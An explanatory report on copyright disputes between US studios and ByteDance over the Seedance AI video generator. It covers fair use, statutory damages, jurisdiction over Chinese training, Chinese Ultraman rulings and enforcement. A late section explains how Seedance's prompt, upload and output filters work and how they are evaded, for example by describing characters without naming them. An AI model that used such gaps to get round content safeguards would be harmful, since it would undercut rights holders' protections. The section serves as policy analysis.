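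In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material "for a highly similar purpose". The trial judge had reached the same result in 2025, finding for Thomson Reuters on purpose and market effect and for Ross on the other two factors, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. (Jenner & Block is also the firm that wrote Disney's letter to ByteDance.)

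Ross's search engine answered questions with passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed anyone a headnote. Ross therefore lost only because of what it had copied to train the system. That helps the studios, because output that contains no copied material does not necessarily excuse copying during training. But Ross was selling lawyers a substitute for Westlaw, while ByteDance sells a video tool with many uses unrelated to Paramount's programmes.

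Ross's system was also not generative, a point the court stressed, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Lawyers quoted there expected other parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, reads the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges did fair use "a disservice" and should not have protected the headnotes so readily. The criticism about the headnotes would not help ByteDance, since *Star Trek* is clearly original enough for copyright.

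Without evidence of what ByteDance copied, the training claim could go either way.

### The case against Midjourney

The closest test of these questions is Disney and Universal's lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney. A court in Los Angeles has since combined it with a similar suit by Warner Bros. As in the ByteDance letters, the studios make both a training claim and an output claim (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). David Singer, who wrote Disney's letter to ByteDance, is also the studios' lead lawyer in this case.

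Midjourney answered in August 2025 that training was fair use. It also accused Disney of inconsistency, according to the headline of PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying 'Have It Both Ways' with AI* (2025). It later demanded documents about the studios' own use of AI, arguing that if studios train models on unlicensed material to make storyboards, that would show that the whole industry does it. According to Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026), Singer called the request a fishing expedition and said that the studios did not want to shut Midjourney down, only to stop it copying their films and series.

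The court allowed only part of the discovery Midjourney wanted. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* says that the studios must produce material relevant to market harm, technical safeguards or the orders they are seeking. Tushnet reports that in June 2026 the court refused to make Disney reveal prompts that had not produced the images in its complaint. Those failed prompts would have helped Midjourney, because the user seems more responsible for a character who appears only after 50 carefully worded tries than for one who appears at the first request. ByteDance would want similar records in a case about Seedance.

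Midjourney also invoked *Cox* when it asked for judgment on the contributory claim on 21 July 2026. It argued that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It also said there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to make it, as Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports. ByteDance would struggle to make that second argument if Netflix is right about ByteDance's official accounts. The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion does not affect the claim of direct infringement against Midjourney.

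The judge had not ruled on the motion or on fair use by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). But on 29 September the court approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data. Nobody has this kind of evidence for Seedance. Midjourney must copy every image and video dataset used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copies must include captions and other labels. A named person must also swear that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath.

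Experts could search those files for a particular film and perhaps trace where it came from. If ByteDance produced similar files, Paramount could check whether its films were used for training instead of calling the training "self-evident".

### What the letters could add to the damages

Since *Cox*, a cease-and-desist letter does little to make a company liable for its users' infringement. It can still greatly increase what a direct infringer has to pay, because it can help show that the infringement was wilful. A studio can choose statutory damages, which the law provides for owners who would struggle to prove their losses. A court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

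| Registered works infringed | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7,500 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million |

The table omits the number of clips because the law gives one award for all of a defendant's infringements of the same work. If Seedance users made a million clips that copied a single film, the film's owner could recover no more than $150,000 in statutory damages, though the number of clips might persuade a jury to choose a figure near the top of the range. The one-award rule also means that a studio needs to prove only one infringement of each work.

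The training claim could therefore be worth far more than the output claim. Clips of SpongeBob might count as infringing one work or a few, depending on how the court treats a character who appears in many works. Training on 300 episodes could count as infringing 300 works, for a maximum award of $45 million. Courts have counted television episodes separately before. In a case about programmes that stations broadcast without a valid licence, a jury awarded $31.68 million for 440 episodes, or $72,000 each. A studio could not collect twice for an episode that ByteDance had both trained on and imitated.

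Bloomberg Government notes that the possible damages in *Bartz* exceeded $1 trillion. That exposure helps explain why Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement covered far fewer books than the millions of files Anthropic had downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates and many books had not been registered in time. To claim statutory damages, a copyright owner must generally have registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or soon after publication, as major studios routinely do.

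To win more than $30,000 per work, a studio has to prove wilfulness. Disney's letter would help prove it for clips that Seedance produced after 13 February, especially clips of characters the letter named. The letter is much weaker evidence of wilfulness in training, because ByteDance had finished training Seedance 2.0 before it arrived. Warnings about earlier models, or internal messages about where the videos came from, would be better evidence. ByteDance could also answer that it honestly and reasonably believed training to be fair use, and the 2025 rulings make that defence more plausible. A similar defence for near-copies of SpongeBob would be much harder to sustain.

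Instead of statutory damages, a studio could claim its actual losses and ByteDance's profits from the infringement. It could also ask the court to order ByteDance to stop infringing. For companies of this size, an order that kept Seedance out of the American market could matter more than $1.5 million.

### What trademark and unfair competition add

Paramount's trademark claim would be strongest against a generated video that showed a Paramount logo, or an advertisement for Seedance that used SpongeBob's face. The owner of a very famous mark can sometimes also object to uses that weaken the mark's link with the brand, even if nobody is confused.

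Trademark and unfair competition claims cannot simply replace a weak copyright claim. In *Dastar* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the trademark rule against misstating the origin of goods concerns who made the product, not who first created the ideas or expression in it. Paramount therefore could not use that rule merely to complain that Seedance had copied its stories. Federal copyright law also overrides state unfair competition claims that amount to the same complaint. Paramount would need evidence of something besides copying, such as customers who believed that ByteDance had a licence.

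## Could an American court reach a service launched in China?

An American court could probably hear a claim about Seedance clips that ByteDance itself showed or sold to people in the United States. It might have no authority over training that took place entirely abroad. A studio would have to show that American copyright law covers the alleged act and that the court has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular ByteDance company being sued. To collect any money, it would also need to find property that a court can seize. ByteDance's large American business helps the studios with jurisdiction and payment, but much less with the training claim.

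### Training on servers abroad

The leading case in California on copying abroad is *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe*. In 1994, the Ninth Circuit held that American copyright law does not apply to infringement that takes place entirely abroad, even if someone in the United States authorised it. MGM had authorised companies to sell the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine* on video cassette, at home and overseas, and the owners of the rights said that it had no permission to do so. A three-judge panel first held that MGM could be liable for the foreign sales because it had authorised them from the United States, but a larger panel of the same court reversed that decision.

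If ByteDance copied Disney's films onto servers in China and trained Seedance there, Disney would therefore have no American copyright claim over the training, even if an executive in California had approved it.

ByteDance's American subsidiary has already made a similar argument about a different law. YouTube creators accuse it of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to download videos for AI training. In its motion to dismiss, ByteDance (2026) argued that the rule against bypassing such protections does not apply abroad, and that the creators had not identified anyone who broke it in the United States. On 2 October 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of the protections. The case concerns models such as MagicVideo,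 according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026), and not Seedance 2.0.

The studios' best answer to *Subafilms* would be evidence that some of the copying took place in the United States. ByteDance Seed, the team behind Seedance, has laboratories in the United States, China and Singapore, so staff at the American laboratories might have handled training videos. ByteDance might also have downloaded films from American servers. Nobody has published evidence of either for Seedance 2.0.

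A single infringing copy made in the United States could let a studio seek profits earned abroad. In a 1998 case about news footage of a beating during the Los Angeles riots, the Ninth Circuit held that "at least one alleged infringement must be completed entirely in the United States" before an owner can recover for related infringement abroad, according to RCFP, an American press-freedom group. The court later limited that recovery to the infringer's profits. If ByteDance made a training copy of a Paramount film in California and then used it in China, Paramount could try to claim profits that ByteDance earned from it abroad, but it would have to show which profits came from that copy.

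### From Shanghai to Los Angeles

Seedance's clips are easier to bring under American law than its training, because people in the United States can watch the clips. The best precedent for the studios is *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska*, a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Poland's state broadcaster had sold a Canadian company the exclusive right to show its programmes in North and South America, but then let American viewers stream 51 episodes from its website. The servers were in Poland, but the court held that the broadcaster had performed the programmes in the United States because people saw them there. The damages came to $3.06 million, or $60,000 an episode.

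Courts in California do not have to follow *Spanski*, and ByteDance would often be in a different position from the Polish broadcaster. Suppose a user in Shanghai asks Seedance for Darth Vader, saves the clip and posts it on X, and somebody watches it in Los Angeles. (China blocks X, so the user would need software to get round the block.)

| Step | Who does it | Where | Does US copyright law cover it? |
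|---|---|---|---|
| Copying films to train Seedance | ByteDance | Undisclosed | Only if some of the copying was in the US |
| Generating the clip | ByteDance or the user, depending on who counts as the copier | Presumably China | No |
| Saving the clip | The user | Shanghai | No |
| Uploading it to X | The user | From Shanghai to X's servers | Yes, for a copy made on an American server |
| Showing it to the viewer | The user, and possibly X | Los Angeles | Yes, if the court follows *Spanski* |

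In this example, ByteDance's own acts may all have taken place abroad. The acts that American law covers are the user's and perhaps X's. Disney could ask X to take the clip down, and X can generally avoid paying damages if it does so promptly. To sue the user, Disney would have to find someone in Shanghai who may have posted under a false name.

Disney could still argue that ByteDance contributed to the infringement in Los Angeles. A company can contribute to infringement from another country, so ByteDance's location would not be a complete defence. But after *Cox*, Disney would also have to prove that ByteDance intended people to infringe.

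The result changes if ByteDance posts the clip itself. If Americans watched the *Bridgerton* clips that Netflix says official ByteDance accounts promoted, ByteDance would look much more like the Polish broadcaster, because it would have chosen the material and sent it to them.

The answer changes again if the user is in Los Angeles. ByteDance's servers would then send the clip to an American customer, whose phone would store a copy in California. ByteDance could still argue that the customer made the copy, but not that everything happened in China. The Chinese launch therefore gave ByteDance a better defence in February 2026 than it would have had if it sold the service to Americans.

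Paramount's trademark claim also depends on location. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the main American trademark claims to uses of a mark in American commerce. Those claims would not cover a SpongeBob clip that ByteDance used only in Chinese advertising.

### The MiniMax lawsuit

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are testing whether a court in Los Angeles has power over a Chinese video company. They sued MiniMax on 16 September 2025, five months before Disney wrote to ByteDance. MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2021 that makes the video generator Hailuo AI and the chatbot Talkie, which competes with Character.AI in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). The studios also sued Nanonoble, a related company in Singapore.

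On 19 December, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. threatened to dismiss the studios' case because 90 days had passed without proof that MiniMax had received the complaint. China accepts papers from foreign courts through its Ministry of Justice and does not allow plaintiffs to mail them. The studios replied that specialists had told them delivery could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. They also argued that courts do not enforce the 90-day deadline against foreign defendants. The case went ahead, and by April 2026, only seven months after the studios sued, Nanonoble was in court asking the judge to dismiss it.

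Blumenfeld rejected the defendants' objections on 22 May. Neither company was based in an American state, so he considered their dealings with the United States as a whole, not just California. MiniMax had applied to register its name with the United States Patent and Trademark Office. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he held that this was enough to establish jurisdiction at this stage. That is a fairly small connection, and MiniMax could dispute it on appeal.

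On the merits, the studios' lawyers had used Hailuo themselves and submitted 52 of the resulting videos. No published passage from the ByteDance letters describes such a test. Nanonoble objected that "a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims*, 2026), meaning that a studio cannot complain of copies it ordered itself. Blumenfeld nevertheless accepted the samples as plausible evidence that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted".

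He also allowed the contributory claim, two months after *Cox*, because MiniMax had used the studios' characters in its advertising. MiniMax called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and paid Instagram users to promote it. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". Netflix's complaint about ByteDance's official accounts is similar, but nobody has tested it in court.

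The training claim also survived. Nanonoble had relied on *Subafilms*, and both defendants argued that the studios had identified no copying in the United States. According to the defendants' account in MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026), the studios alleged only that MiniMax's downloading was "highly likely" to have involved American servers. Loeb & Loeb mention no separate ruling on this argument. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so the defendants will probably raise the argument again once the studios have seen evidence about where MiniMax trained its model.

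Kastner and colleagues reported that by 22 June the parties were heading towards discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The May ruling does not bind another judge in a case about ByteDance, but it shows that being based in Shanghai is not enough to get a copyright suit dismissed.

### ByteDance's ties to the United States

ByteDance has much stronger ties to the United States than MiniMax does. Its subsidiary ByteDance Inc. is a Delaware company, so a studio could deliver papers to it without going through Beijing. ByteDance also has offices in California, including the Culver City office where the MPA sent its letter, and offers CapCut to Americans.

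TikTok used to be ByteDance's strongest connection to the United States. It had about 7,000 American employees before ByteDance gave up control of the US business in January 2026. A joint venture now runs TikTok's American data security and content moderation. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 per cent of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. ByteDance also kept the American advertising and online shopping businesses, so it still does business in the country.

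The separation may be less complete than the shareholdings suggest. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), filed by investors challenging the deal, cites a former TikTok employee who alleges a "deep and ongoing operational relationship" with ByteDance. The investors own shares in competitors, and a court would have to test the claim.

These ties would not settle jurisdiction. A lawsuit against a company based outside the United States must be connected to what the company does there, and selling advertisements on TikTok has little to do with a clip made in Shanghai. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a case against the Polish operator of a pornography site because he had not aimed the site at the United States, even though almost a fifth of its visitors were American. Two years later the same court allowed a suit against a Vietnamese company that had offered its music app to Americans through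 app stores.

In February 2026 Seedance was closer to the Polish case. ByteDance had officially released it only in China, and people unconnected to the company had posted the clips on X. MiniMax had sold Hailuo abroad and advertised it on Instagram, so its American presence, though smaller than ByteDance's, was more closely connected to the dispute. ByteDance's argument against jurisdiction would weaken if it promoted Seedance to Americans through its own accounts or offered it to them in an app such as CapCut.

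A studio would also have to sue the right company. ByteDance Inc. did not dispute jurisdiction when it asked Corley to dismiss the YouTube case, and it would have had little chance of winning that argument because it is a Delaware company. But if a Chinese subsidiary trained Seedance, suing the Delaware company might achieve nothing. The Chinese software firm Beijing Meishe faced a similar problem when it sued four TikTok and ByteDance companies in the United States over copied computer code. In September 2025 the judge sent the main infringement questions to a jury but ruled against Meishe on its claims against the parent, ByteDance Ltd., according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Can't Escape Trial in Copyright Suit Over Video Tech*.

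### What Chinese courts could offer

The studios could avoid these problems by suing in China, where ByteDance launched Seedance and has its headquarters. China protects American films under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. In 2016 a Shanghai court ordered the makers and distributor of a Chinese cartoon to pay Disney and Pixar about 1.35 million yuan (then almost $200,000) for copying two characters from the *Cars* films.

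Chinese courts have also ruled on AI services that generate a protected character, the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The plaintiff was the company that holds the Chinese rights to him.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. The defendant ran a website that produced pictures of Ultraman when users asked for him. It had not trained the model itself but paid another company for access. The court still held that the defendant had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. American lawyers would have argued at length over whether the defendant or its users had made the pictures, but that question was not a serious obstacle in Guangzhou.

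The court ordered the website to filter prompts so that ordinary requests for Ultraman stopped working. It also found that the company had failed to take reasonable care, because the company gave rights holders no way to complain, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the defendant had not done the training. ByteDance could not make the same argument about Seedance, which it trained itself.

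The second case, in Hangzhou, is closer to what happens when a Seedance user uploads a picture. Users of an AI platform had uploaded images of Ultraman to train small add-on models that other people could use to draw him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in 2024 that the platform had helped its users infringe but had not infringed directly, and an appeal court upheld the decision that December. Ultraman was famous and the models were easy to find, so the platform should have known about them and acted.

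This standard is lower than the American one because *Cox* requires intent, while the Hangzhou court held a company liable for infringement it ought to have known about. A studio seeking to hold ByteDance liable for its users' infringement might therefore have a better case in China than in California.

But a Shanghai court later cleared a platform in a case about a similar add-on model of Medusa, a character from a popular Chinese fantasy series. The platform had acted after a complaint, and the court held the user who had made the model liable instead. On that reasoning, ByteDance could protect itself by responding quickly to letters like Disney's, at least where users had supplied the pictures.

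China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also apply to services offered to the public in China. They require developers to use lawfully sourced training data and not to infringe intellectual property in training. Providers must handle complaints, stop generating unlawful content once they find it, and correct the model or take similar steps. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

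The training rule is more explicit than anything in American copyright law, but the studios would still have trouble using it. Regulators enforce the measures, and a studio that sued would need to prove what ByteDance had copied. The Hangzhou court also suggested that training could be lawful if the developer did not aim to reproduce a work's original expression. Neither Ultraman defendant had trained a large model on copied films, so the cases did not settle whether such training is lawful.

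The biggest drawback of suing in China is the size of the damages. The Guangzhou court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the plaintiff had asked for, and the Hangzhou award was 30,000 yuan. Chinese law allows up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) when losses are hard to prove, and more for serious deliberate infringement if the owner can prove its losses or the infringer's profits. Even so, a studio with hundreds of registered works could hope for far more from an American jury. A Chinese court order to filter Spider-Man out of Seedance might be worth more to Disney than the damages.

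There is some evidence that Chinese courts will rule against ByteDance. Meishe won six copyright cases against ByteDance's Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing in June 2023, according to the complaint summarised in the Northern District of California's *Beijing Meishe Network Technology Co., Ltd. v. TikTok Inc*. Meishe is Chinese, so those cases are weaker evidence of how an American studio would fare during a trade dispute.

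### Is enforcement nearly impossible?

Commentators often say that it is nearly impossible to enforce an American judgment against a Chinese company, which is close to the truth if all of the company's property is in mainland China. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American ones, starting in 2017 when a court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment in a business dispute. But guidance published by China's Supreme People's Court in 2022 excludes intellectual property judgments from the more generous approach it set for other cases. The guidance also lets courts refuse the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss, which would be a problem for American statutory damages.

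A studio could collect from ByteDance in the United States, though. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that TikTok's American business was worth about $14 billion. At that price, which many investors thought was low, ByteDance's stake is worth about $2.8 billion, far more than the $150 million maximum for wilfully infringing 1,000 works. ByteDance also earns money from American advertisers and shoppers. But a judgment against one ByteDance company does not automatically let a studio seize the assets of another, which is a further reason to name the right defendants.

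ByteDance has also tended to defend and settle American lawsuits rather than ignore them. In 2022 a federal judge approved a $92 million settlement of privacy claims against ByteDance and TikTok. TikTok settled a copyright suit with Meishe a month before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Video Tech Copyright Suit One Month Before Trial* (2025). A company that wants to keep selling to Americans has good reason to obey American courts, because a judge can order it to stop offering a product in the United States and hold its American subsidiaries in contempt if they disobey.

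ByteDance can make an American case slower and more expensive by starting another in China. When the patent company Velos Media sued it in Texas in 2025, ByteDance asked a Chinese court to set the terms of a licence. In February 2026 the Texas court issued an injunction to protect its case from interference, and ip fray's *Velos Media met only limited opposition from TikTok to anti-antisuit motion* (2026) reports that TikTok offered little opposition.

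MiniMax would be harder to collect from because it has less to lose in the United States. But it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its co-defendant is in Singapore. Courts in both places can enforce American money judgments, usually if the defendant was present in the United States or agreed to the American court's authority. A studio could also try to seize money that American app stores owed MiniMax for subscriptions.

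## What safeguards did ByteDance add, and how well did they work?

ByteDance announced its first limits four days before Disney's letter and listed most of the others in late March 2026, when it released Seedance 2.0 in the video editor CapCut. Some of these safeguards block clips and others only show where a clip came from, but none removes what the model learned about Spider-Man in training. The copyright filters blocked some harmless requests, and there is little public evidence of how often they failed to block studio characters.

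### Faces and voices came first

On Monday 9 February, the operators of Jimeng announced that users could no longer upload realistic photos or videos of people as reference inputs, TechNode reported. They made the change after Pan Tianhong's voice demonstration, because of concerns about privacy rather than film rights. Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before making a digital avatar, which makes it harder to build an avatar of someone else from a photo found online.

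A ban on uploaded faces would not stop a user from requesting Tom Cruise by name if the model had learned to draw him in training. Robinson's clip of Cruise and Pitt appeared on X a day or two after Jimeng announced the ban. He may have made it earlier, or the ban may not have applied to his account yet. But if he used only a two-line text prompt, as he said, the ban would not have stopped him.

### The paused launch and the CapCut release

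By mid-March ByteDance had added copyright filters to the Chinese service, according to heise online's *Copyright trouble*. The company had planned to release the model worldwide that month as an app and as an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that ByteDance had paused the launch because of its disputes with the studios.

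The pause was short, and by 25 March CapCut had released the model to some paying users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists later expansions to more of South America, Africa and the Middle East on 25 March, Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. ByteDance did not announce a settlement with the studios before it went ahead, and according to a report on Black Belt News Network, it was unclear whether the company had resolved the legal issues.

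Americans got access to Seedance 2.0 sooner than early coverage suggested. On 31 March, The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) called the United States "conspicuously absent" and said that ByteDance had offered no firm timeline. CapCut opened the model to paying American users a week later, though No Film School's *Seedance 2.0* article quotes CapCut's warning that "It might take some time for the model to reach everyone." The release also weakened one of ByteDance's defences, because the company could no longer argue that it had offered Seedance only in China for clips that Americans made in CapCut.

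CapCut said that ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams had tested the model with an outside "redteaming" partner, which tries to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults. CapCut did not name the partner or publish the results.

### Safeguards that block a clip

CapCut checks the user's prompt, any reference material they upload, and the finished clip. The company has published few technical details, but such filters usually work in similar ways.

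The simplest prompt filter compares the user's words with a list of forbidden names. It would block a request for Darth Vader but miss one that described him without naming him. In the Sony researchers' test of image generators, prompts without names still produced recognisable characters, celebrities or logos more than a quarter of the time. The filter can also block innocent requests, because *Cars*, *Frozen* and *Up* are Disney titles as well as everyday words. A language model that reads the whole prompt can distinguish a frozen lake from the film *Frozen*, but it will also make mistakes.

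Checks on uploads cover pictures, video and sound, but they don't help when the user uploads nothing. A ban on all real faces is fairly simple to enforce, because detecting a face is easier than working out whose it is, but the ban also stops people from using their own. For characters, the software can turn an upload into a short numerical fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known images. This catches copies of a film poster but may miss a new drawing of the same character. An image classifier, a model trained to recognise what a picture shows, is better at catching new drawings but may also reject an unrelated villain in a black helmet.

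The check on the finished clip can catch what the earlier ones missed, such as Vader appearing in response to a prompt for "a menacing warlord". CapCut says it reviews generated content "before it's shown to users". Such checks typically sample frames to save computing power. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, so software that sampled one frame per second would check only 15 and could miss a character who appears briefly. It would also miss a copied voice unless ByteDance checked the soundtrack separately. Blocking a finished clip also costs the company more than blocking a prompt, because the model has already generated the video.

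The filter can only detect pictures and names of characters that ByteDance has added to it. CapCut therefore promised to improve its blocking through "direct collaboration with creatives and rightsholders". A studio that supplied names and pictures of its characters would probably get better protection than one whose minor characters ByteDance had to find itself.

CapCut says it aims to block "unauthorized" generation of intellectual property, but a clip of SpongeBob doesn't show whether the user has a licence. A filter that blocked every clip of him would also block lawful parodies and, unless ByteDance made an exception for Paramount's staff, clips made by them.

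These checks operate outside the model and don't change its weights. If ByteDance switched them off, the model could presumably generate Vader as well as it did in February. ByteDance has not publicly said that it retrained or altered the model to remove that ability. The CapCut release came about six weeks after Disney's letter, which is plausibly enough time to build filters but a short time to retrain a large video model on a cleaned dataset.

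### Labels that trace a clip

CapCut puts a visible mark on AI-generated clips, so viewers can tell how a clip was made unless someone has edited the mark out. The mark could weaken Paramount's trademark claim, because a viewer who sees it is less likely to think that Paramount made the video. It doesn't help ByteDance against a copyright claim, since a clip can copy SpongeBob even if no viewer is misled about who made it.

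CapCut also attaches C2PA Content Credentials, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. The process works roughly like this:

1. When CapCut exports a clip, its software writes a short record of the clip's origin, including the use of AI.
2. The software calculates a hash of the video, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the file.
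3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Another platform can use a matching public certificate to check that the record came from CapCut and that the video has not changed since.

The credential can be lost because it is attached to the file rather than embedded in the picture, and many websites drop it when they compress an upload. Its absence therefore doesn't show whether AI made a clip, and even a valid credential can't establish whether the clip infringes copyright.

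An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that people do not notice but a detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the video, it can survive compression that removes a C2PA record, although heavy editing may damage it. CapCut says its watermark will help the company identify Seedance clips even after someone has shared or altered them elsewhere, but it has not published a test of this.

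In their February letters, Sony and the MPA had to rely on social media posts to attribute clips to Seedance. The watermark could remove that doubt, because ByteDance can now check a clip with its detector. However, CapCut said the tool "will help us identify" clips and did not offer studios access to it.

Only one of the three tracing measures, the invisible watermark, was new. The Next Web presented the visible marks and C2PA records as part of the response to Hollywood, but CapCut lists them among measures it already had. ByteDance also had regulatory reasons to label its output. Chinese rules already required labels, and The Next Web noted that similar European requirements were due in August 2026.

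### Monitoring and takedown

CapCut says it reviews material before and after users upload it, and takes reports from users and rights holders. If it finds an infringing clip, it can remove the clip and perhaps adjust its filters to stop similar ones. But clips can spread before monitoring catches them. According to The Information, some of the February clips drew millions of views on X almost at once. ByteDance doesn't own X, so a studio that wants a clip removed from there still has to ask X.

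ByteDance makes the model and owns the editor, but in the United States the joint venture moderates TikTok's content. The Next Web therefore overstated ByteDance's control there when it wrote that the company also controls TikTok and so could in theory enforce copyright from the moment someone makes a clip until viewers see it.

### Seedance 2.5

ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 on 23 June at a conference in Beijing. A test version for businesses was already running, and the company aimed to launch it publicly in early July, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*. The model launched on 31 July. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit, and users can extend them several times.

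CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) said that subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America would get the video model starting the following week. The United States was not on the list, although American subscribers could immediately use the new image generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro. ByteDance may have held the video model back because of the studios, but CapCut gave no reason.

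The safeguards CapCut published in July were much the same as those in March, and it applied them to both Seedance and Seedream. Paramount's letter had covered both models. In March, CapCut had also restricted making videos from images or footage of real faces "in this initial rollout", but the July list left this out. It included only a policy against the unauthorised use of likeness, enforced by blocking prompts, moderating content and acting on users' reports. CapCut may have kept the restriction without listing it, but the words "initial rollout" suggest that it was always meant to be temporary.

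The filters also have more to check in the new version. A user can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips per request, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), compared with nine, three and three for Seedance 2.0. If the image check wrongly rejected 1 per cent of harmless pictures, and its mistakes were independent, it would block about 9 per cent of requests with nine harmless pictures and about 26 per cent of requests with 30. ByteDance could reduce these rejections by making the check less strict, but then more pictures of Spider-Man would get through.

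In August ByteDance was also running a closed test of Seedance Studio, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* ("Seedance 2.5 is here, but is the industry really ready?"). The platform takes a user from the first idea to a finished film.

### Too strict and too loose

Customer complaints are the clearest evidence that the filters had an effect. Heise online reported in March that paying users in China were increasingly complaining about refused prompts that had nothing to do with copyrighted material. The report doesn't show how common the problem was, because it includes no figures and people whose requests went through had no reason to complain.

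Even an accurate filter can produce many such complaints when it looks for something fairly rare. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, and 2 per cent of them ask for a studio's character. A filter that caught 95 per cent of those requests and wrongly refused 3 per cent of the others would block 19,000 infringing requests and miss 1,000. It would also refuse 29,400 harmless ones, so most of its refusals would be mistakes.

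The Next Web also wrote in March that testers could still produce "likeness-adjacent" characters, which suggest a real person or a copyrighted character without quite reproducing them. It did not name the testers or give a success rate, so this shows only that the filters were imperfect. Such characters could still be unlawful, since even a slightly altered Spider-Man could be substantially similar to the original.

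The later version, Seedance 2.5, seems to have done better. In August, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* ("Seedance 2.5 has begun blocking the creation of Cruise and Pitt deepfakes") reported that a new study had found that the model blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property, including a repeat of the Cruise and Pitt fight. PlayGround.ru is a gaming site reporting someone else's research, so its account is weaker evidence than the study's own prompts and results would be.

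The MPA has also assessed the safeguards favourably, saying that ByteDance took its feedback and put new guardrails in place, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The August announcement of its agreement with ByteDance said that Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro reflected "continued advances in IP protections", as quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). Having just signed the agreement, the MPA had an interest in making it look worthwhile. But it had called infringement a "feature, not a bug" six months earlier, and its members would suffer if it praised filters that plainly failed. Outsiders cannot check its judgement because neither side readily shared specific details of the guardrails, according to Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual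 Property on TikTok* (2026).

### Seedance in other companies' products

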